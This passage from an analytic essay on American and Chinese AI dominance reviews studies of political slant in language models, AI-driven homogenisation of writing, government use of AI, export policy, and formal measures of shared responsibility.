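| Use | Whether to accept a suggestion | How many other people accept the same one |
| Publication | Whether to publish the text | How much of the web comes from AI |
| The next model | Which new texts to train on | How far earlier models have already shaped those texts |

Governments and companies sometimes use AI to promote their values on purpose, but a model can also become slanted without anyone intending it. Suppose a company hires all its raters in one city and asks them only to choose the more helpful answer. If most of them find familiar views more helpful, their ratings will favour those views.

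In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether a model's preferences among countries came from its pretraining text, as many researchers had assumed. They compared the base and chat versions of seven small open-weight models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, using short stories about two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied the countries' roles and the order of their names so that a habit of picking the first country would cancel out.

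Six of the seven base models were close to neutral towards China. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. After post-training, three of the four Chinese models favoured China more, and all three Western models favoured it less. This pattern is only suggestive, because seven models shifting at random would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger support (p = 0.03). Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China after post-training. The base models may also have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

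The experiment shows when the slant appears but not whether anyone wanted it, although the paper's title attributes the slant to "the humans". A developer that ordered its staff to favour China and one that simply hired raters who read Chinese newspapers could end up with similar models.

### Whose side the models take

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of models' political slant across countries, tested 19 models from eight countries on 3,991 politically relevant figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. The researchers first made an ordinary request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of Snowden on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This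 avoids asking a model directly for its opinions, which tends to produce inconsistent answers.

The main difference was on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55 per cent of the variation. Models tended towards the progressive end when answering in English, French or Spanish. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the maker's region and the language of the question affected the answers. One outlier was Teuken, a German model whose developers had tried to reflect European values.

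Slant here means a difference between models, not a distance from the truth. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral position exists. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that political scientists define ideology by a pattern of positions, without reference to a neutral baseline.

Newer models don't reliably take their home government's side. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models vote on the full texts of 5,555 contested resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. The United States opposed 2,104 of these while China and Russia (previously the Soviet Union) supported them. GPT-5 supported 96 per cent of those 2,104, Gemini 83 per cent and Claude Sonnet 65 per cent, so all three American models mostly voted against the US position. The Chinese model DeepSeek supported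 only 36 per cent, which put it closest to the US position.

Chupilkin's explanation is that models learn from texts full of stated principles, while governments often act against the principles they state. To protect an ally, a government may vote against a resolution that calls for peace or development in words few people would object to.

The country supporting a policy can affect a model's rating more than the policy's content does. In a separate experiment, *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models rate economic and security policies described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policy substantially lower when the supporter was China or Russia. DeepSeek mostly didn't, but it also rated those policies lower when it had to justify its scores. In their justifications, the models often treated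 Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a warning about surveillance, data security or sovereignty.

This result bears most directly on hegemony because these models sort policies much as the US government does when it contrasts its own "trusted" technology with China's. The sorting may sometimes be reasonable, since a government's record is evidence about how it will carry out a policy. But a ministry that asked an American model to compare two offers of data centres might get an answer that depended partly on which countries made them, even if the terms were identical.

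Differences between models can also be small. *PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests that would shift power from one side to another. The models were biased against the United States when it stood to lose power, but average refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction, so the bias did not come from the developer's nationality.

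A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and 15 answered differently in the two languages. The study marked models down for refusing to answer or repeating Beijing's position. DeepSeek scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 in English, while several Western models scored worse in Chinese. Two people who use the same model in different languages may therefore get different political answers, which weakens the idea that one model spreads one set of values.

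### How similar different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined more than 70 models and concluded that they give much the same answers. Competition between American and Chinese developers may therefore give users little choice of views. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They measured how alike the answers were using cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and is close to 1 when their meanings are close.

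Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the answers may be similar because developers share data sources or train on other models' text, but they could not check this because companies keep their training data secret.

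Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the result with 15 newer models. Two answers to the same request can be alike in topic and length, such as two sentences about iPhone cases, even when their ideas differ. To see how much this raises the similarity score, they measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and length don't explain all of the similarity. The score is also flawed because it is sensitive to text length, according to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026).

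The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, and it reported that the answers formed two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant image, the river, and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their 750 answers and in 90 per cent of a set of the original study's answers. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and rewording the request reliably produced more variety. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so it is unclear whether AI models are more repetitive than a crowd of human writers, many of whom would also think of a river.

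These studies suggest that models from rival countries can write in a similar style but differ in their political judgements. DeepSeek and OpenAI's models wrote similar advertisements but cast very different votes on UN resolutions. Users who want a different answer can often get one by rewording the request or changing the model, so a model's default answers have the most influence on people who do neither.

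### What AI suggestions do to people's writing

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for leave. Randomly selected participants got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with one key. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and always Christmas for festivals.

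The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a small to medium effect (0.44 standard deviations). AI also moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than the reverse (0.22 against 0.12 standard deviations). A simple classifier identified the writer's nationality correctly for 91 per cent of texts written without AI and 84 per cent of those written with it. For the emails, which mentioned no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 per cent, not much better than guessing.

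The AI suggestions also changed what people wrote about. Without AI, Indian participants described Diwali, the festival of lights, with details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. The examples written with AI had more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Three Indians who received suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food and none of those writing alone did, though with so few people this could be chance.

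The similarity test makes the result look more certain than it is. It treats 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the texts and each text appears in dozens of pairs. The classifier offers some independent support because it doesn't rely on counting pairs.

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) extended the question to newer models and to people writing in their own languages. They registered their hypotheses before the experiment and analysed emails from 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each participant wrote to a boss three times: once alone, once with a direct AI draft available and once with an indirect, apologetic one. They counted apologies, polite requests and similar markers per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them when writing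 alone.

| | Change with a direct draft | Change with an indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 3.70 markers | 0.23 markers |
| American participants | 0.53 markers | 4.90 markers |

The figures show the size of the change per 100 words, regardless of direction. Each group's style changed most when the draft was foreign to it, so the effect does not require a Western model or a formerly colonised country. A model with Japanese defaults could presumably make Americans write more apologetically.

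However, on average more than 85 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails almost had to resemble it. Sakai and colleagues also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast in style. In ordinary use the contrast would be smaller, because all three models they used wrote more indirectly when the request was in Japanese. The experiment shows that people will send an email in a foreign style if they are given a draft in that style, but not how often they would get such a draft.

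Neither experiment asked people to write again later without AI, so neither shows that their own style had changed. The evidence about beliefs is also limited. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its opinion. That makes a change of belief plausible, but an opinionated model differs from one that only suggests pizza first.

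### When AI text trains the next model

People publish much of what they write with AI, and developers may collect it as training text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-assisted text in UN press releases rose from 3.1 per cent in early 2023 to 13.7 per cent by the third quarter of 2024. The share had reached 11 to 14 per cent for UN teams in most regions and about 20 per cent for those in Latin America and the Caribbean. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tracks the spread of AI-associated vocabulary in journalism.

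A small calculation shows how strong the feedback could be. Suppose 60 per cent of human authors favour one side of a question, and a model trained on their texts exaggerates the majority. If it follows the rule of squares from the earlier market example, it takes the majority's side in 69 per cent of its answers. Suppose also that 14 per cent of the next model's training text comes from AI, about the share in UN press releases. The majority view then makes up

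0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 69 ≈ 61 per cent

of the training text. After several more models it settles at about 62 per cent. If AI writes half of the text, it settles at 75 per cent.

In both cases the drift stops because the share of human writers who hold the majority view stays at 60 per cent, however often the cycle repeats. If more writers adopt that view from what they read, this share rises too, and the minority view could almost disappear. The feedback therefore depends more on whether people change their minds than on the amount of AI text. Developers can also weaken it by filtering AI text out of the training data or keeping older human writing in it.

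Nobody has yet traced a value all the way from one model's answers, through published texts, to the next model. Lyu fears that academic writing will converge on the "smooth, balanced, conventional" prose that models produce, but presents this as a risk, not a measured result.

### AI drafting and advice in government

Shared models would affect world politics most directly if governments used the same few to form their policies. Many officials already use AI. The US State Department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI and expanded its internal chatbot, StateChat, across the department, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. In Britain, draft guidance recommends light models for simple tasks and names Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT as examples (Internetua, relaying Tom's Hardware). Anthropic's models run the GOV.UK chatbot, which brings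 the number of American suppliers in the British government to three.

It is harder to find out how much government text AI models write. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, reports that *The Telegraph* ran 260 British government publications through an AI detector. About 7 per cent, or some 18 documents, appeared to be wholly or partly AI-written. The detector attributed 85 per cent of one defence ministry report to AI, and more than 70 per cent of some Foreign Office material. Such detectors can mistake formulaic human prose, which is common in official documents, for AI text.

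Drafting a report is also different from deciding what it should recommend. Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, asked ChatGPT for policy advice. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, do not use chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Narayan has also urged MPs to stop writing speeches with ChatGPT. In November an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, but the government said nobody used the suggestions (EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026)).

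AI can influence ministers even if they never use a chatbot. The British government used its own tool, Consult, to speed up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. If such a tool consistently grouped an unusual objection with a more common one, ministers might never learn of the unusual one.

Some governments limit this influence by restricting how officials use AI. In Ireland, the prime minister's department does not use AI for speeches, social media posts or answers to parliamentary questions, and the health department bars generative AI unless staff make a business case for it. The enterprise department allows AI for research and first drafts. The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) describes a common trend of letting AI assist with official documents but not write them.

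Small states have a strong reason to use AI in diplomacy. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own assistant with open-source software and wrote that he didn't dare switch it off. Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, suggests that a delegation of five with its own AI could match the drafting and analysis of a mission of fifty. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) also predicts that developing countries will benefit at the UN, where officials spend much of their time on procedural text. A country that becomes able to propose its own amendments gains influence, even if a foreign model helps word them.

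The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested what seven models from 2024 would recommend in a crisis. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned 400 scenarios written by experts into 66,473 questions by inserting different countries. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void because it wants the natural resources on the other side. The model must advise the country either to accept the border or to send in troops.

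Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Two of the three more aggressive models were American, so nationality did not explain the difference. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If two countries in a dispute consulted the same model, it might advise one to be firmer than the other only because of the country's name.

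Jensen and colleagues stress that these questions have no correct answers and that their scenarios simplify real decisions. They also tested models on their own, while real officials have colleagues, instructions and intelligence reports, and can ignore a model's advice. To find an effect on relations between states, researchers would have to compare the decisions of similar officials with and without a model, or trace an actual decision back to a model's answer. The claim that shared models change world politics is therefore still a hypothesis.

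### Consent or habit

People can consent in Gramsci's sense without having thought about what they consent to, so habit can contribute to consent. But an Indian writer who presses a key to finish a sentence may only want to finish the task.

Much of the observed behaviour looks like habit, or even indifference. Participants in the Indian and American experiment accepted only 12 per cent of the suggestions they saw. They typed past most of the others within half a second, probably without considering them. Indian participants were willing to use the AI, and accepted a larger share of its suggestions than Americans did, but it did not always suit them. They edited accepted suggestions slightly more often, in 64 per cent of tasks compared with 59 per cent for Americans.

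Some people refuse to use AI. In the email experiment, 97 per cent of Japanese participants asked for both AI drafts, but only 64 per cent of Americans did. One American who declined said that writing from how they really felt was "more genuine". The Americans were more reluctant to use American AI than the Japanese participants were, so refusing a model need not be a protest against foreign influence.

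*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports in its title that people rely less on a writing assistant when it is presented as having values. If that holds generally, part of a model's influence depends, like Bourdieu's *doxa*, on users not thinking of it as having values. By the earlier test of acceptance, users would accept a model's values only if they knew its slant and still preferred it to an equally good alternative.

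Even then, they might not be consenting to American leadership. Someone who adopted GPT-5's apparent view of the United Nations would side against the United States on nearly all the resolutions that Washington opposed and China and Russia supported. American companies could spread the same values worldwide and leave their users more critical of the United States.

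## How much of AI dominance is planned

The American government openly seeks dominance in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody intends it. A statement by President Trump at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's web page on the plan, *AI Action Plan*, says more bluntly that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Eight years earlier, China's cabinet, the State Council, had declared that it wanted to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

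But a government can want something and get it without having caused it. Whether a result was planned depends on whether an actor declared the aim, whether its actions helped produce the result, and whether the result would have happened without them. The answers may differ for China's strength in open-weight models, America's lead in compute, and other countries' dependence on both.

### China's plan and China's companies

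Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that China deliberately built its AI empire as a state project. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of their essay, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), Beijing mobilised ministries, local governments and state banks to carry out its 2017 AI plan. In 2026 China's leaders also pressed for more influence over global AI standards.

Much of the plan supports this reading. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage", a group of world-leading companies, and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at the time. Officials were to help Chinese companies buy foreign ones and to speed up the use of AI in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. They were also to promote Chinese technical standards abroad, so that Chinese products would follow. The industry ministry soon added a three-year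 plan with measurable targets, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several documents that filled in the details.

The plan also gives companies a bigger role than "state project" suggests. Under "Market-Dominant", one of its basic principles, companies choose the technology while the government plans, sets rules and provides support. The market was to provide most of the financing, with guidance from the state.

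Chinese technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). When the plan appeared, investors were already busy meeting chatbot start-ups and the Shanghai metro carried advertisements for English lessons taught by AI, according to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). The State Council claimed that China already led the world in speech and image recognition. Some of the progress that looks like the plan's success therefore began before the government wrote the plan.

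Censorship, an older policy that the Chinese government adopted to control information, also helped these companies as a by-product. Google closed its search service in mainland China in 2010 because it would no longer censor results. That left most of the market to Baidu, which became one of the country's first big investors in AI.

Open-weight models are the part of China's position where it is hardest to tell how much was planned. Chinese laboratories have become the world's dominant publishers of them, according to CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download*. The 2017 plan made open-source sharing a basic principle and promised to support companies that built open platforms, but general support for open source is not the same as a decision to publish a particular model's parameters. Infobae also reports a fear that models anyone can modify will weaken the Communist Party's control of information,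 which gives the government a reason to dislike the practice. Chinese regulators review models for safety and ideology, so the state could probably have stopped the publication of open models but chose to allow it.

The companies had commercial reasons to publish their models. A developer that is short of chips cannot serve hundreds of millions of users, but it can win users by letting them run its model on their own machines. This is an inference from the companies' situation. If it is right, American chip controls helped produce China's lead in open models, which was the opposite of their purpose.

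Once a model is public, it can spread without anyone planning it. CIGI gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers at McGill University in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. Their work made a Chinese model more useful in Africa without anyone in Beijing having to arrange it.

The Chinese state has done less to win a race for the most advanced models than Americans often assume. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a national project to build human-level AI would require. Its main AI programme, AI+, does not mention human-level AI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Beijing's preliminary plan for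 a national network of data centres may change this, but companies have already released models without it.

State planning explains more in robotics. Xi Jinping called for a "robot revolution" in 2014, and under the 2017 plan China aimed to sell its robots on world markets. Even without government direction, China's enormous manufacturing industry would have created demand for robots. The government's influence is clearest where it promotes standards and supplies land, energy and capital, which Infobae says the state provides when the market does not.

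### America's "absence of mind"

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt attribute American dominance to private capital, light regulation and export controls that officials improvised. They consider this the more usual way to acquire an empire, and cite the historian John Robert Seeley's remark that Britain seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind".

Seeley made the remark in *The Expansion of England* (1883) while complaining that the English paid too little attention to their empire. He thought policy had helped Britain acquire it, and in the same lectures he presented Britain's eighteenth-century wars with France largely as a struggle for colonies and trade. British ministers had fought for particular possessions, but few people thought about the empire as a whole. Read this way, the comparison with the United States still works, but it leaves room for a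 good deal of deliberate policy.

Private capital paid for most of the American lead, but the chip controls of October 2022 are harder to call improvised. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces them to a small group of officials, several of whom had worked at the same Washington research centre. Some feared that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a permanent advantage. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had already recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment, more federal research money and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Schmidt therefore helped to prepare the policy that his essay now describes as ad hoc. *Winning the AI Race*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded, also refers to an "existing strategy of pursuing American AI dominance".

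The controls were clearly meant to hold China back. They came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the officials who wrote them can hardly have been planning for foreign ministries to rent American chatbots.

The United States would probably have led even without the export controls. The first column of figures below uses Epoch AI's count of where AI chips ended up between 2022 and 2026. The second assumes that without the controls, China would have had three times as many chips and no one else would have had fewer.

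| | With the controls | Without them, if China had three times as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 60% |
| China | 10% | 25% |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 15% |

The tripling is only an assumption, but it shows that the controls may account for much of the gap between the United States and China. Everyone else's share would have been smaller without the controls, so the controls do not explain why other countries are weak.

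Light regulation was also partly deliberate policy. The action plan rejects "bureaucratic red tape" and tells the government to create conditions for "private-sector-led innovation" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), which is close to China's "Market-Dominant" principle. The two governments also treat open models similarly. The American plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" but leaves developers to decide whether to publish them. The contrast between a planned Chinese approach and an accidental American one is therefore sharper in the essay than in the official documents.

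The United States does look improvised in how its policies conflict. The Biden administration tried to deny China advanced chips. Trump's advisers still saw a race but defined winning it differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI systems on American chips to Chinese systems on Chinese chips. Yet the action plan also asked for tighter enforcement of the chip controls and new controls on parts for chip-making machines.

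The government's treatment of Anthropic changed even faster. Fried, of the Hudson Institute, writes that the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its models. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the secretary of war declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. The June restrictions on its newest models followed. By November the administration was expected to name Anthropic among its AI "national champions", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. A government with a settled plan for its leading companies would not have changed its treatment of one of them so much within nine months.

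In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that such reversals happen because measures that serve one of Washington's goals can damage another. The goals are staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive.

### The export programme

The clearest American attempt to plan for worldwide adoption is the executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), which aims to ensure that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The "stack" is all the layers of AI production. A White House (2025) announcement quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as wanting to make sure that "the world continues to run on American technology", which implies that the world already depended on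 it before the programme.

Between April and June 2026, 78 groups of companies applied to the programme. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The government helps the chosen groups find foreign buyers but does not give them contracts. They may also get faster export licences and access to federal finance. By November the British government had been testing its American chatbot for more than three years. The programme could spread American AI further, but it came too late to have caused the existing dependence.

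The programme may not have much effect in future either. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The department has since announced a second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. Their members will often have found the buyer already, which makes the warning more relevant. The programme would make the most difference where a buyer could not afford an American system without federal finance, or where a Chinese company would otherwise have won the contract.

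The US government can also shape a market by lifting its restrictions. When Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, American companies offered advanced technology in return for investment and cheap energy. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt call these agreements imperial concessions in all but name. The companies wanted the deals but could not have shipped chips without Washington's permission, so neither the companies nor the government planned the result alone.

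Ben Buchanan, one of the officials to whom *Wired* traced the chip controls, thinks the government directs the industry too little. He and Tantum Collins argue in *Foreign Affairs* that "the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits" and that American dominance may erode unless companies and the government strike a new bargain. The need for a new bargain suggests that Washington has not been in charge from the start.

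### Companies as planners

Companies have their own plans. Public Seminar (2026), in a review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*, outlines three of them. Amazon rents infrastructure to as many users as it can, OpenAI builds the most advanced general models to attract a mass of users, and Google adapts AI tools to particular industries. Each strategy succeeds if customers come to rely on the company, so companies do intend dependence in a commercial sense. But a company that wants foreign customers need not care what those customers' governments could do if Washington cut them off.

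In Washington, however, AI companies have often appealed to rivalry between countries. The day after the 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI action plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer, which collected these examples, also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", meaning a secret national effort to build human-level AI. He said OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales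 pitch".

Several of the companies had money at stake. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a defence contract worth $249 million, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both had urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China.

The companies present their views as sincere. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and proposed that a coalition of democracies stay ahead by restricting its rivals' access to chips. OpenAI describes the contest as one between democratic and authoritarian AI. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company that holds it, but it may still be sincere. Transformer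 accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. It discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research centres behind the Biden administration's policy, and it includes that connection in its criticism.

It is harder to show that the lobbying changed the outcome. American officials and defence contractors were alarmed by the 2017 Chinese plan as soon as it appeared, and two large powers would probably have competed over AI without any encouragement. The companies also wanted different policies. Anthropic's view of chip exports resembled Biden's policy and Nvidia's resembled Trump's, so the election did more to decide between them than either company could. In 2024 opponents of a Californian safety bill, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was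 that it singled out the largest models even when their uses were harmless.

Lobbying probably shaped the terms of the race more than it caused the race. It gave officials a reason to prefer fast construction and light rules, which suited the leading companies. Several of Trump's AI advisers had also come from the same circle of investors and companies, so some of the arguments reached the administration without lobbying.

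Declaring a race can also make it more real. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the action plan appeared. A Chinese participant pointed out that its opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

### Leading and being depended on

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt add that the two countries' intentions may not have mattered much to the final structure. In their view, scaling laws led both to the same outcome, because a country without enough energy, capital and compute cannot take part at all. Open-weight models lag the leading models by only a short time, which makes this threshold less absolute than they suggest. But their argument separates two questions that talk of a "race" confuses, which country leads and why all the others have to follow one. Governments have fought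 hard over who leads, while the need to follow owes more to the cost of the technology.

Leaders can also want AI for reasons that have little to do with dominating other countries. The historian Harold James, in *USA und China*, thinks that Trump and Xi both see AI as the key to supremacy, but that each country also wants it to solve a domestic problem. The United States hopes to grow its way out of a national debt of more than $40 trillion, and China needs machines to replace a shrinking workforce. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what "winning" would look like.

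An actor can therefore intend to lead without intending, or even foreseeing, that much of the world will depend on it. This is a good description of most of the companies and of the officials who wrote the 2022 chip controls. It also fits China's 2017 plan fairly well. The State Council wanted foreign customers and influence over standards, but most of the plan concerns Chinese factories, farms, hospitals and courts.

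The American government's pursuit of AI dominance has not been unplanned since July 2025. The executive order sets out to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" by replacing them with American technology, and the action plan warns against allies becoming "dependent on foreign adversary technology". Officials who describe Chinese exports in these terms must know that American exports can have the same effect. They have at least foreseen and accepted the dependence, and they have openly aimed at dominance. An American AI hegemony would therefore no longer be wholly unintended, although most of the choices that made it possible were made before the government declared this aim, by people who were trying to sell a product, hold back a rival or answer questions on a government website.

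## Who is responsible when no single actor causes the outcome

Suppose many people's separate choices make other countries dependent on American AI, and that dependence does serious harm. For instance, a cut-off might leave hospitals open to cyberattack. To decide who is responsible, lawyers and philosophers usually begin by asking who caused the harm, but their simplest test for causation gives the wrong answer here.

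### Why the "but for" test fails

Under the "but for" test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works for a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist, but it fails when an outcome has more contributors than it needs. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election that Mr. B wins by 11 votes to 0. He would still have won if any one voter had switched sides, so by this test none of the voters caused his victory.

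The test also fails when one contributor would have replaced another. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first and shatters it, the bottle would still have broken without her, because Billy's rock would have hit it a moment later. AI suppliers are often in Suzy's position. If Anthropic had turned down the work on the GOV.UK chatbot, OpenAI or Google would probably have taken it.

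The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some other situation their model allows. If five of the eleven voters had chosen Mr. B's opponent, each of the other six would have been decisive, so all eleven are causes of the actual result. Suzy is also a cause, but Billy is not, because his rock never hit the bottle.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares this approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Six votes were enough to elect Mr. B, and in any set of exactly six, each vote was necessary.

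### Degree of responsibility

If all eleven voters are causes, it still seems that each is less responsible than a voter in a 6–5 election would be. Chockler and Halpern measure this with the degree of responsibility, which shows how close one actor's choice was to making the difference:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the actor decisive. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for each voter on the winning side, so each has degree 1. An actor who is not a cause has degree 0.

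Suppose seven AI developers keep scaling up their models, and their country stays dominant only as long as at least three of them do. If one stops, six are left and the country stays dominant. A developer becomes decisive only when it is one of exactly three still scaling, so four others would have to stop first. With k = 4, each of the seven has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), or 1/5.

The degrees add up to 7/5. They need not add up to 1, because each measures how close one developer was to deciding the outcome, and several developers can be equally close.

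One way to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the seven developers is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation. If the developers stop one at a time in random order, the dominance ends when the fifth stops. Each developer's share of the responsibility is its chance of being the fifth, which is 1/7.

| Developers still scaling | Degree of responsibility of each | Sum of the degrees | Shapley value of each |
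|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/5 | 1.4 | 1/7 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1.7 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

When some actors stop, both numbers rise for those who continue, so a company that says its choice makes no difference has a weaker excuse after a competitor pauses.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility can be compared across situations, while a Shapley share compares the participants within one. It also points out that the degree can miss differences between participants. Suppose player 3 could have changed the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. All three have degree 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds and the others a sixth each. In AI, player 3 might be the only manufacturer of advanced chips, and players 1 and 2 might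 be developers.

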